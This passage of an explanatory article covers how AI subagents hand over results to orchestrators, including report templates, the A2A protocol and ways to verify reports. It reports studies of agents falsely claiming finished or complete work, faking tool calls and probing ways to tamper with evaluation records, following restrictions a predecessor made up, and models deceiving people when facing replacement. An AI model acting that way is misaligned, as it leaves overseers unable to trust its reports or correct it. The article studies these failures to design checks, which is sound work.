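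The evidence is clearest for including qualifiers. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 office scenarios, each with a conversation containing facts that the next agent needs. Some of these facts have qualifiers, which either restrict who may learn the fact or hedge it with words such as "not confirmed". One model summarised each conversation, and another graded how well the summary preserved each item, from 0 (missing) to 1 (intact).

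| Model | Conditions, no strict limit | Conditions, 40 words | Conditions, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.919 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.774 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.711 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

When limited to 25 words, the models left out 25% to 39% of the conditions altogether but none of the facts. (The paper's abstract gives different averages for the conditions, about 0.80 without compression and 0.57 at 25 words, but the pattern is the same.) A 25-word limit is harsh, and GPT-5-mini lost little at 40 words. However, compression reduced the score for conditions to 0.28 on 493 transcripts that other researchers wrote, so the invented scenarios probably don't exaggerate the problem.

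An agent that gets a fact without its condition treats it as an ordinary fact. When GPT-5-mini received a private detail with no condition attached, it disclosed it in 44 of 48 cases. Adding "use discretion" reduced this only to 35, while stating plainly that the detail was confidential reduced it to 2. A subagent should therefore state outright any limit it is relying on the orchestrator to respect.

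A report can also mention a condition without making clear that it is mandatory. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that finds a document lacks the security approval it needs before anyone sends it out. The handover mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document. In one set of tests, ordinary handovers weakened the requirement every time, and 54% of them led to a forbidden action. When the researchers passed on the reviewer's finding directly, no agent took a forbidden action. The rate in everyday use is probably lower than 54%, because the researchers set up the receiving agents not to stop for mere caveats.

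Open questions are harder to measure, since a summary can't easily include what its writer doesn't yet understand. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) used 56 small games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered all of them. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each used its own round and the previous note to write a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent. All six models learned less when the rounds were split among eight agents. With four of the models, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds.

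If a note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too almost 90% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only about one time in seven. Many rules can only be found by comparing several rounds, and the writers no longer had the observations from earlier rounds. When Liu let each writer reread the records of all earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, in the ten games where each had lost most. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, recovered only 40%.

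Summaries can also add information that was not in the original record. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined the summaries that agents write for themselves when their context window fills up. In a small share of them, the agent had added a permission or requirement that the record contradicted. The paper also cites a case from OpenAI in which an agent followed restrictions that its predecessor had made up.

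### When to pass the artefact

The remedy in the UT Austin slides is to pass on the artefact itself instead of a retelling. The subagent saves its findings in a file and sends the file's location, as Anthropic's research subagents do with their larger results. Every later agent then reads the original, however many agents handled the task in between.

This matters most when another agent will build on the work or check it. In the slides' example, a reviewer receives the exact changes to a program without the builder's explanation, so it has to judge the changes rather than agree with the explanation. Files are also safer when nobody knows yet which details will matter, as in Liu's games. A description is enough when the orchestrator only has to choose the next step. For example, it can be told that the import has finished without receiving the 194,000 rows.

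Passing on a long file in full fills the orchestrator's context window, which the subagents were supposed to prevent, and the receiver may misread it. It can also expose private details. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the full conversation with all its conditions, it disclosed private details in 20 of 48 cases, compared with 2 of 48 when it got a handover with one explicit condition. A larger model given the full conversation did so only once. The retailer's service files contain letters of complaint, which the orchestrator doesn't need to read.

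The best report is usually a short description with the file's location and a pointer to the relevant line. The orchestrator can then check one claim without reading the rest.

### The parts of a report

The table shows what the loyalty subagent could report after it received the fuller assignment and stopped at the 6,000 rejected addresses.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Status | Partly done. I have stopped and need a decision. |
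| Result | 194,000 of 200,000 records are in the new database. The import tool rejected the addresses in the other 6,000. |
| Evidence | Import log: loyalty/import.log. Rejected records: loyalty/rejected.csv. I counted the records in the new database and got 194,000. |
| Constraints checked | EU rule: I sent records only to the supplier's server in Frankfurt (log, line 12). Spending: €0 of my €1,800. |
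| Deviations | I set 1,200 of the loaded records to "inactive" because they have status code 9. The assignment didn't mention this. |
| Uncertainty | Code 9 seems to mark customers who asked us to delete their data. My only source is a manual from 2016 (page 31). |
| Open questions | Do the shop accounts and the service files use code 9 too? |
| Decision needed | May I spend €2,400 on a correction service in Ireland, €600 more than my share? I need your answer by noon on Thursday. Until then I'll leave the 6,000 records out. Someone also has to decide whether to delete the 1,200 inactive records. |

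The subagent could have written "194,000 records moved, 6,000 address errors outstanding" instead. That is also true, but the orchestrator would probably have treated the errors as a minor problem. With the full report, the orchestrator can release €600 from the reserve, warn the shop subagent about code 9, and ask the head of customer operations about the deletions. It would have done the same if it had read the whole log and the manual.

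Most parts of the report supply something that summaries tend to lose. The evidence line keeps the sources, and the lines on uncertainty and open questions keep the hedges and the loose ends. The status line comes first because it determines how the orchestrator should read everything below it. (If every subagent picks its status from the same short list, ordinary software can read it too.)

Under "constraints checked", the subagent gives the facts behind each check, here the Frankfurt server and the €0, so that the orchestrator can combine them with what its other subagents report. If the subagent wrote only "EU rule: complied", it would repeat the mistake of the two agents that reported 50%, because the orchestrator could only accept or reject the claim. The subagent could have got the facts wrong or made them up, so this part only helps if the orchestrator can check them.

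The report should list as deviations any step the assignment didn't name, even a harmless one, and any use of an outside service. Suppose the orchestrator had again forgotten to pass on the EU rule and the subagent had used the service in Virginia. The subagent wouldn't have known it was breaking a rule, but it could still have reported that it sent 6,000 addresses to an outside company, and the orchestrator, which knew the rule, could have reacted.

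The wording of the last part follows an experiment by Sun and colleagues. They took 64 handovers, most of which no longer presented a requirement as binding, and added four items: that the work must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. When the researchers left out the instruction to stop, 7% of the agents went ahead. When they left out any one of the other items, no agent took a forbidden action, but an agent that has stopped still needs to know whom to ask.

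Nobody seems to have tested these eight parts together, and one of Liu's results suggests the form alone may not help much. Liu asked some agents to write their 300-character notes as a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open. In the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol had lost most in the chain, the next agents scored 1.57 out of 5 with the ledger, against 1.65 with ordinary notes. The ledger didn't help because the writers hadn't worked out the rules. A template helps when a subagent knows something it wouldn't otherwise have mentioned, as with the loyalty subagent, which had known about code 9 since Wednesday.

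A subagent may also fill in a template without checking its work. If it can skip the part on deviations, the orchestrator can't tell whether there were none or the subagent forgot to look. Requiring an entry may not help, because the subagent could write "none" every time. Asking for a specific fact, such as a list of every outside address to which the subagent sent data, makes it harder to answer without checking.

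### What hospitals learned from structured handovers

Doctors have a similar problem at every change of shift and have tested templates on a much larger scale. *I-PASS* is a checklist for handing over a patient. Its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

Nine children's hospital programmes in the US and Canada introduced I-PASS between 2011 and 2013. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compares 5,516 admissions from the six months before the introduction with 5,224 from the six months after. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%. Injuries caused by errors fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, while unpreventable injuries stayed about the same. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient,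 compared with 2.4 before.

The study has no control group, so some other improvement in the same period may explain the drop in errors. The stable rate of unavoidable injuries and the staggered starting dates make this less likely. Still, only six of the nine hospitals had a significant drop in errors, and medication errors, the most common type, hardly changed. The programme also included workshops, role play, observation by senior doctors and a poster campaign, so the study can't separate the effect of the checklist from theirs.

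Later results are less encouraging. *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) randomly assigned nine of 18 medical teams in a Vancouver hospital to a different structured handover. These teams handed over a third more patients to the night doctor, but 4.8% of the patients they handed over suffered an error, compared with 4.1% for the other teams. The trial recorded only 20 errors, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) followed surgeons for 18 months after they adopted I-PASS. Their handovers remained more complete than before, but readmissions and complications didn't change significantly.

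All of this evidence is about people. It supports the idea that senders leave out things they know and that a fixed list makes them leave out less, which probably applies to agents too. The size of the benefit doesn't carry over, because hospitals had to overcome habit and time pressure, while an agent will fill in a form as soon as its prompt contains one. A doctor who receives an incomplete handover can also examine the patient, but an orchestrator can inspect a subagent's work only if the subagent has saved its files and said where they are.

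### How long a report can be

The loyalty subagent's report is around 200 words, or roughly 300 tokens. Three such reports take up less than 1% of a 200,000-token context window. A hundred would take up about 15%, and more if each subagent reported several times. The orchestrator of a small group therefore has room for reports longer than one line, though its context is still limited enough that logs and tables are best left out.

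Longer reports are better, up to a point. In the ten of Liu's games where GPT-6.1 Sol had lost most in the chain, raising the limit on notes from 300 to 1,500 characters lifted the average score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because the notes then had room for observations that the writer couldn't yet explain. Raising the limit to 3,000 characters brought no further gain. The right length will differ for other work, but one or two sentences is probably too short for a report on unfinished work.

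Strict length limits can also make agents cut more than they have to. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, agents took turns to share facts, and the first speaker could use up to 21 tokens. Its three relevant facts needed 19, but its instructions advised sending at most two facts. The temperature requirement was missing from 40 of 60 conversations with the larger Qwen model, and the group gave seven wrong answers, all in cases where a necessary fact was missing. An organisation that limits the length of reports should apply the limit only to the description of the result, not to the constraints, deviations and decisions.

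Agents can instead keep reports short and let the orchestrator ask for more. In the lookup task with the larger Qwen model, asking first used 2.6 times as much computation as a single message, since each exchange means running the model again. The orchestrator also needs a sign that there is something to ask about, so even a very short report should name each open issue in a few words, such as "Code 9: see file", which is enough to prompt a question.

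The orchestrator faces the same choices when it reports to the head of customer operations, who got one line on Wednesday saying the move was on schedule. If the orchestrator writes each day's update from the previous day's version, it is summarising a summary, as the agents did in Liu's chain. It should go back to the subagents' reports each time. The head of customer operations doesn't need the import log, but does need to know about the 1,200 customers who may have asked for deletion.

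## Message formats and task states

The loyalty subagent's report opened with "Partly done. I have stopped and need a decision." The orchestrator can understand this, but the ordinary software that carries the messages can't reliably tell it apart from "Done". If the subagent also has to set a status field to one of a few permitted values, a simple program can read the field and hold back the final result until somebody decides.

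Other parts of a message can also have a fixed structure. Software can find a deadline or a file's location in named fields, and a fixed set of message types shows whether the sender is asking, answering or refusing. A program applies these rules the same way every time, even when the orchestrator's context window is nearly full.

### KQML and FIPA-ACL

Researchers designed formats like this long before language models. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) came out of a US defence research programme in the early 1990s. Each KQML message had a type, such as "ask-one" or "tell", and content in any language the two programs shared. Later in the decade a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), published a successor, FIPA-ACL, whose 22 message types include request, inform, refuse and failure. FIPA also prescribed the order of some exchanges. An agent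 could refuse or agree to a request, and if it agreed, it later had to report a failure or a result. This let software track which requests were still open.

A shared format didn't guarantee shared meaning. Developers of KQML systems chose which message types to support and added their own, so two systems that both used KQML often couldn't communicate. A FIPA-ACL message could name the vocabulary it used, but this helped only if both developers had built in the same vocabulary and interpreted it the same way. FIPA also tried to define precisely what each message type meant. For example, an agent was supposed to "inform" another only of something it believed, but the receiver couldn't check this without examining the sender's internal state.

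Language models can interpret ordinary words, which reduces the vocabulary problem but doesn't remove it, as the word "stable" in the power grid example and the retailer's status code 9 both show.

### MetaGPT's standard documents

Many early groups of language-model agents coordinated through free conversation. MetaGPT (2023) replaced most of that conversation with standard documents. Its agents took the roles of a small software company. A product manager wrote the requirements, an architect wrote the design, a project manager wrote the task list, and engineers then wrote the code. The agents put their documents in a shared pool, and each took the ones it needed for its role.

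MetaGPT's format fixed which document each agent had to give the others, but the documents were written in ordinary language. Sarkar and Sarkar (2025) write in *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* that MetaGPT produces clear output on step-by-step work such as software development, but may adapt poorly when a task has no fixed structure or changes along the way.

### The states of a task in A2A

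Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could delegate work to each other without sharing their memory, tools or plans. Its developers froze the current version, 1.0, on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026). The project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August, as Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Ghumare counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A, though some of them may not use it much.

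A retailer that owns all its agents has less need of a standard for strangers. The task states are useful to it anyway, because an orchestrator needs the same information about its own subagents. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines nine:

| State | Meaning | Can the task continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task. | Yes |
| Working | The agent is working on it. | Yes |
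| Input required | The agent needs more information. | Yes, after a reply |
| Authentication required | The agent needs a credential or an approval. | Yes, after it gets one |
| Completed | The task has finished successfully. | No |
| Failed | The task has finished with an error. | No |
| Cancelled | The task ended before completion because of a cancellation. | No |
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to do the task. | No |
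| Unspecified | The state is unknown. | Unclear |

Suppose the retailer's agents use A2A. The orchestrator sends the loyalty subagent its assignment, and the subagent's software creates a task with a unique number and the state "submitted", then "working". When the only suitable correction service costs more than its share of the budget, the subagent changes the state to "input required" and attaches its question. The orchestrator releases the extra €600 and replies with the same task number, so its answer reaches the right task. The subagent resumes work, corrects the addresses and loads the records. It attaches the import log as an artefact and sets the state to "completed". If the new supplier's database had broken down permanently, the subagent would have set the state to "failed" instead. Either state closes the task, and A2A rejects further messages to it. If the orchestrator finds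 a mistake afterwards, it has to open a new task, which can refer to the old one.

The "input required" state lets a subagent ask a question and keep its task open, which the subagents in Anthropic's 2025 research system couldn't do. By default, the orchestrator's call returns as soon as the task finishes or the subagent needs something, so the orchestrator gets the question without waiting for the rest of the work.

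The state helps only if the agent uses it. In one of the specification's examples, a customer writes only "Book me a flight", and the agent asks where they want to fly from and to. The booking agent that bought a ticket from the wrong airport could have guessed even with the same state available.

A2A has no state for partly finished work. If nobody answers the loyalty subagent by noon on Thursday, it has to stop with 194,000 of 200,000 records loaded and mark the task either completed or failed. "Completed" is defensible, because its assignment allowed it to leave out records if it listed them. But anyone who reads only the state won't know that 6,000 customers' records weren't loaded.

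The specification also separates messages from results. Agents should deliver results as artefacts and not rely on messages for critical information, because an orchestrator that briefly loses its connection may never receive some status updates. The subagent's warning about code 9 therefore belongs in a report attached to the task, not in a progress message, where even a perfectly worded warning could get lost.

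### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 to connect models to tools and data. Before that, as Sarkar and Sarkar explain, developers had to write separate code for each combination of model and tool. MCP gives them one standard connection. Ghumare distinguishes MCP, which covers how an agent uses a tool, from A2A, which covers how one agent delegates work to another. The loyalty subagent, for example, could use MCP to operate the import tool and A2A to receive its assignment and return its result.

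The distinction is less clear in practice. A developer can present an agent to other agents as a tool. Sarkar and Sarkar argue that MCP can also carry communication between agents, for instance by notifying them when a shared resource changes.

### What software can enforce

Agents sometimes file an answer before their peers have replied. For example, an orchestrator might write its final report when the shop task is "completed" but the loyalty task is "input required" and the service task is "working". A short program can block the report until all three tasks have ended. It can also require the report to mention any task that failed or was rejected, so that the orchestrator can't leave out work that a subagent refused to do.

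The "input required" state records that the subagent is waiting, but it doesn't stop the subagent from paying for the correction service in the meantime. To prevent that, the owner has to connect the state to the subagent's permissions, for example by disabling the payment tool until an answer arrives. According to the second part of Ghumare's guide, a request for authorisation in A2A grants nothing by itself, and a credential that an agent receives for one interruption doesn't automatically cover later messages. If the orchestrator approves €2,400 for the address service, the subagent can't treat this as approval for a second purchase.

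A2A has no field for a deadline in its messages or tasks, whereas FIPA-ACL had one for the time by which the sender wanted a reply. Developers can add a deadline to the optional data that travels with A2A messages and tasks, and the owner's software can then request cancellation when the deadline passes. Cancellation may fail, and it doesn't take back records that the subagent has already sent.

The A2A specification requires very little evidence. A task must have a number and a state, but the explanatory message, the time of the last change and the artefacts are all optional, so a bare "completed" is valid. The retailer should add its own requirements, such as rejecting "completed" from a subagent that moves records unless the subagent attaches the import log, the number of records and a list of the outside addresses it contacted. These match parts of the report template that the loyalty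 subagent used. A2A allows such additions through extensions, and one of the specification's examples attaches sources to the claims in a research summary.

### Comparing protocols

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared four protocols: A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora, a decentralised protocol. It left out MCP because MCP serves a different purpose. Within each test, only the protocol changed, while the model, prompts, tools and pattern of communication stayed the same.

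In one test, a planner and a small team of agents answered questions about documents, and a language model graded their work from 1 to 5. In another, a coordinator divided 1,000 entries from a collection of search queries among four workers. A third test ran eight agents in a ring and shut down three of them every two minutes. The last column of the table shows the rate at which the group found answers after the shutdowns, as a share of its rate before them.

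| Protocol | Document tasks answered (average) | Quality (1–5) | Mean response time | Answers found after failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 9.29 | 2.51 | 9.70 s | 98.9% |
| ACP | 5.25 | 2.27 | 9.66 s | 92.4% |
| ANP | 7.28 | 2.14 | 11.36 s | 87.0% |
| Agora | 6.27 | 2.33 | 13.14 s | 81.3% |

The speed differences are the most solid result. ACP and A2A were statistically indistinguishable, and both were clearly faster than the other two protocols. Message format explains almost none of the gap. With four workers, encoding and decoding a message took 4 milliseconds in Agora and 0.13 in ACP, while their average response times differed by about 3.5 seconds. Du and colleagues attribute the gap to how the protocols set up connections and negotiate each request.

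A2A's lead on the document questions is harder to interpret. The paper gives only averages for this test, and ANP came second on tasks answered but last on quality, which suggests a lot of noise. The proposed explanation is that A2A's light, turn-based messages suit a planner with a team, but no experiment isolates that cause. The percentages in the last column also make small differences look large. All four groups found answers to about 15% of the questions before the failures, and to between 12% and 15% afterwards. The researchers treat this figure as a sign of whether messages still got through, and don't claim that it measures correct work.

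Another result suggests caution about small differences between protocols. Du and colleagues built a router, a program that picks a protocol for each part of a system. In the failure test it picked A2A, and the group recovered in 6.55 seconds, compared with 8.00 seconds for A2A without the router. Both runs used A2A, so something else must have saved the time. The saving was far larger than the differences among the four protocols, whose recovery times were all within 0.05 seconds of each other.

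Du and colleagues explicitly reject a universal ranking, and part of their comparison is out of date. Ghumare reports that ACP merged into A2A in August 2025, two months before the paper first appeared. A2A 1.0 followed five months after the paper. The results give the retailer a reason to test speed and recovery before choosing a protocol. They don't show which protocol would best keep the EU rule in force, because no test gave the agents a principal's constraint to respect. They also don't show whether structured messages work better than free text, since every group used a structured protocol.

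### What a rigid format costs

Experiments on message content address that question more directly, with mixed results. The four fixed items that Sun and colleagues added to handovers prevented forbidden actions, whereas the ledger format in Liu's games didn't improve the notes. A strict format can even stop communication, as it nearly did for the GPT-5-mini groups that kept misformatting their emails. Free text would have let some of those messages through. Limits within a format can also do harm, as when a two-fact limit led Chu and Shen's agents to leave out a fact the group needed.

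The order of the fields may also matter. A language model writes a message in order, so if the status comes first, the agent commits to "completed" before it has written down the counts that might have pointed to "failed". An orchestrator, however, benefits from reading the status first. The owner can accommodate both by letting the subagent go through its evidence in free text and then fill in a form that starts with the status. The form should keep at least one open field for information its designer didn't anticipate, such as status code 9.

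Formats also change. A2A 1.0 renamed the task states, so a program written for the previous version may no longer recognise "working". It also enforces message order more strictly, so some irregular sequences that the earlier version tolerated now cause errors while the agents are running. Ghumare notes that the JavaScript developers' toolkit reached 1.0 only in July 2026, four months after the specification. A single owner can update all its agents together, but a company that works with other firms' agents may have to support both versions for a while.

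### Valid forms with wrong answers

The simplest example in the A2A specification is a question about today's weather. The agent marks the task "completed" and attaches an artefact that forecasts sunshine and a high of 75°F. Neither the question nor the reply names a place. The example only illustrates the format, but software would accept the same reply from an agent that had looked up the wrong city.

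The program that checks the form accepts false answers just as easily. Suppose the loyalty subagent reports "completed", 200,000 records, a log file and no outside addresses, although it sent 6,000 customers' details to the correction service in Virginia. The program will accept the report because every required field has an entry of the right type. The subagent chose the status and filled in the fields itself, so to catch the error, the program would need a record that the subagent didn't write, such as the network's own log of where the data went.

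## Whether a report is true, and how to check it

Comparing the report with the network's log could reveal the transfer to Virginia. Other false reports need to be compared with something else, such as the finished work or the sources behind a claim. Every comparison takes time or money, so it helps to know which false reports to expect and which check would catch them.

### Reported status and actual status

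Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, built a group of agents called Reboot. It rewrites programs from C, an older programming language, into Rust, a newer one that prevents many memory errors. A worker agent ends each attempt with a status, which may or may not be accurate. The researchers classified the possible faults by setting the reported status against the actual one. Four of them are false reports:

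| Worker reports | Actual status | Fault | Reboot's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | It could continue | False blocking | Suggest a next step |
| More work needed | It is making no progress | Misjudged progress | Suggest a different step |
| Done | The objective is not met | False completion | Check the output and send back the problems |
| Infeasible | There is another way | False infeasibility | Ask a person |

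The worker may also correctly report that it is stuck, repeat the same status without making progress, or crash. If it keeps repeating itself, Reboot asks a person for help.

A false report that a task is blocked or infeasible wastes time, but it draws attention because the work stops. A false report of completion draws no such attention. For example, the orchestrator will investigate if the loyalty subagent wrongly reports that it is blocked, but has no reason to look again if the subagent wrongly reports that every record has arrived.

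### Checking the output and the history of reports

Reboot has two remedies. The first is to check the output regardless of what the worker reports. A validator agent runs the tests and looks for cheating, such as a program with the expected answers written into it, and then another agent reviews the code. This catches false reports of completion but doesn't help a worker that is stuck. The second remedy is a manager agent that compares each report with earlier ones, decides whether the worker is making progress, and suggests what to try next. This can reveal that a worker is stuck in a loop, but not whether its code is correct.

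For example, one worker had to add a feature to a JavaScript interpreter. After its first attempt, 122 of 168 tests passed, and it reported that more work was needed. The manager saw the number rise to 129, 143 and then 150, and let the worker continue. When the worker reported "done" at 168, the validator confirmed the result, but the reviewer found 11 compiler warnings and the manager sent the work back. On another program, a worker said it was infeasible to remove the unsafe code. A person overruled it and suggested another approach. The worker then repeatedly reported "done" with unsafe code still in place, until the manager escalated the problem.

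Reboot translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. The agents escalated 125 problems. Another agent, acting on the user's behalf, resolved 96 of them, and a person dealt with the other 29 in about five minutes each.

All six translations passed every test the group had. On separate tests that the agents never saw, they passed between 62% and 92%. The group's reports of "done" were therefore true by its own tests, but some of the programs were still far from equivalent to the originals. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues ran each translation once and did not test the group with either remedy removed. Their results show that a group with both remedies can work for days with little help, but they don't show how much each remedy contributes.

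### How false completions add up

Suppose an orchestrator hands out 100 subtasks. The subagents finish 80 and correctly report them as done, but they also report half of the 20 unfinished ones as done. The orchestrator receives 90 reports of "done", of which 80 are true, so each one has an 89% chance of being true.

That may be good enough for a single subtask, but a project often depends on all its subtasks. If the retailer had split its records into ten batches and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten reports of "done" were true would be 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%.

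A check that catches 90% of the false reports and never rejects a true one would let through only one of the ten false reports. Of the 81 reports left, 80 would be true, or 98.8%. The chance that ten of them are all true would rise to 88%, so a modest improvement in each report makes a large difference to a project that depends on all ten.

### How often agents report work they didn't do

The assumption that agents report half of their unfinished work as done is invented, but plausible. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models collections of files to review, such as a company's payment software or a set of mathematical proofs, each small enough to fit into the model's context window. The researchers used the record of tool calls to see which files the agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if the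 agent had seen even one line unique to it.

Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap. Even if every agent that covered all the files said so, only 47% of the claims of a complete review would have been true.

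The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work, because simpler collections had failed to produce the behaviour reliably and the researchers then designed these ones to demand thoroughness.

Using subagents didn't stop the models from producing misleading reviews. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate, more reviews covered every file, but 83% to 100% of those still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. They also cite Anthropic's own documentation, according to which Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

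*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found a lower but still substantial rate in ordinary work. It examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 37% of them, at least one claim contradicted the record of the work or went beyond what the record supported. Some of these claims would do little harm, such as a wrong count of to-do items. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and the agents had then withdrawn, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a challenged claim.

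### Honest errors and incentives

Many false reports look like mistakes. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the changes to the wrong copy of the project, so the developer's request was still open. The agent had done real work, and nothing suggests that it knew about the error.

An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened is harder to excuse, because the record of what it opened is in its own context window. The false claim still doesn't prove that the agent intended to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false completion reports, defines them as reports that don't match the record of the work, regardless of intent.

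Incentives can shape a report without any such intention. Developers train models by rewarding some outputs over others, and if the grader sees only the final answer, a convincing claim of success may score higher than an honest account of partial work. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also suggest that if training tasks were always easy enough to finish, a model could have learned only to claim completion, because the claim would always have accompanied finished work. The difference would show up once the model got a long or tedious task.

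Agents sometimes seem to act strategically. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models attacked the software platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to Smyth and colleagues, the research organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, and some agents had tested ways to tamper with the record because they expected the scorer to inspect it.

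One way to tell whether false reports come from carelessness or incentives is to check which way they are wrong. Careless agents should sometimes report finished work as unfinished. If nearly all the false reports describe unfinished work as finished, something is probably pushing the agents that way. A better way to count would help an agent that miscounts, but an agent biased towards reporting work as done can skew the new count too.

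### Groups of agents as principal–agent problems

Economists have studied biased reports for decades. Principal–agent theory deals with someone who delegates work to a person who knows more and wants something different. It distinguishes hidden actions (moral hazard), such as an employee slacking off unobserved, from hidden characteristics (adverse selection), such as a defect that a used-car seller knows about and the buyer doesn't.

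In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) treat the orchestrator in a group of language-model agents as the principal and its subagents as the agents. They argue that both conditions of principal-agent theory hold. Subagents have information the orchestrator lacks, partly because they don't reveal all their reasoning, and reading everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. The subagents' goals may also differ from the orchestrator's. As evidence, Rauba et al. cite experiments in which models deceived people when facing replacement or a conflict of goals.

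On this view, an agent that secretly works against its instructions is a case of moral hazard, and one that hides its aims until someone trusts and deploys it is a case of adverse selection.

The usual remedy is to change the rules so that they reward honesty and effort. In the paper's example, a miner has a two-in-three chance of finding $2,000 worth of gold if he works hard and a one-in-three chance if he doesn't. Otherwise he finds $500 worth. The employer can't see how hard he works. With a fixed wage, the miner slacks off and the employer expects to make $1,000. A $100 bonus for a rich find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected profit to $1,433.

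Rauba and colleagues answer three objections:

- **Language models may not be rational.** The authors reply that rationality is a useful simplification even for people, and that developers explicitly train models to optimise an objective.
- **Better technology could let the orchestrator see everything.** They reply that some of what a model knows is in internal computations that nobody can yet interpret, and that monitoring will still cost something.
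- **Mechanisms that work on people may not work on models.** They reply that a designer can still limit what agents are able to do and reward the right behaviour.

The last reply is the weakest, because the retailer has nothing to reward a subagent with. The rewards that shaped the model came from its developer, before the retailer used it. The retailer can limit what its agents are allowed to do, monitor them, and test a model before choosing it.

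Asking the model how it would behave is a poor substitute for testing it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did. When the question described the situation only in the abstract, direct answers had a correlation of 0.04 with actual behaviour, and the models understated how often they would do harm. The retailer would learn more by giving the model a few tasks it can't finish and seeing what it reports.

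### How bias limits what a report can convey

A small bias in the sender can make precise reports impossible, as Crawford and Sobel proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, the sender knows something the receiver doesn't, and the receiver has to act on the sender's message without any way to verify it.

Suppose a subagent can measure exactly what share of its task it has finished, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The orchestrator's goal is an accurate estimate of that share, but the subagent's goal is for the estimate to be 0.1 too high, perhaps because it learned in training to look productive. This 0.1 is the subagent's bias, *b*.

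If the orchestrator believed exact numbers, a subagent that was 50% finished would report 60% to seem further along. If the orchestrator knew this and subtracted 10 points, the subagent would report 70%. Each correction would lead to more exaggeration, so the orchestrator could not trust any exact number.

A vaguer message can survive. Suppose the subagent sends "low" if the share is below some cut *c* and "high" if it is above. The orchestrator then estimates the middle of the range, which is *c*/2 for "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "high". For the subagent to stick to this rule, it has to be indifferent between the two messages exactly at the cut. There its preferred estimate, *c* + *b*, has to lie halfway between the orchestrator's two estimates:

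*c* + *b* = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the cut between "low" and "high" is at 0.3. The orchestrator estimates 15% after "low" and 65% after "high". When the subagent is 30% finished, its preferred estimate is 40%, halfway between the two. Three messages would work only with a bias below 1/12, so the subagent can use at most two here. As the bias grows, the cut moves down, reaching zero at a bias of 0.25. At that bias or above, the subagent always sends "high", and the orchestrator learns nothing from the message.

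In this model, asking the subagent for a percentage instead of a word doesn't help. The orchestrator has to reduce the bias or ask for something it can check, such as the number of records in the new database.

### Do language-model agents fit these models?

A sceptic would say that these theories assume too much. A Crawford–Sobel sender has a stable preference about what the receiver believes and anticipates how the receiver will interpret each message. A subagent may have no such preference and may simply have learned to end tasks with a cheerful summary. The experiments that Rauba and colleagues cite put models under unusual pressure, such as the threat of replacement, which a model moving customer records doesn't face.

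Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. A sender with a bias of 0.1 would have reported these two cases differently. The pattern fits a much larger bias, but it fits a fixed, non-strategic habit equally well. In either case, the orchestrator can learn very little from a claim of completeness.

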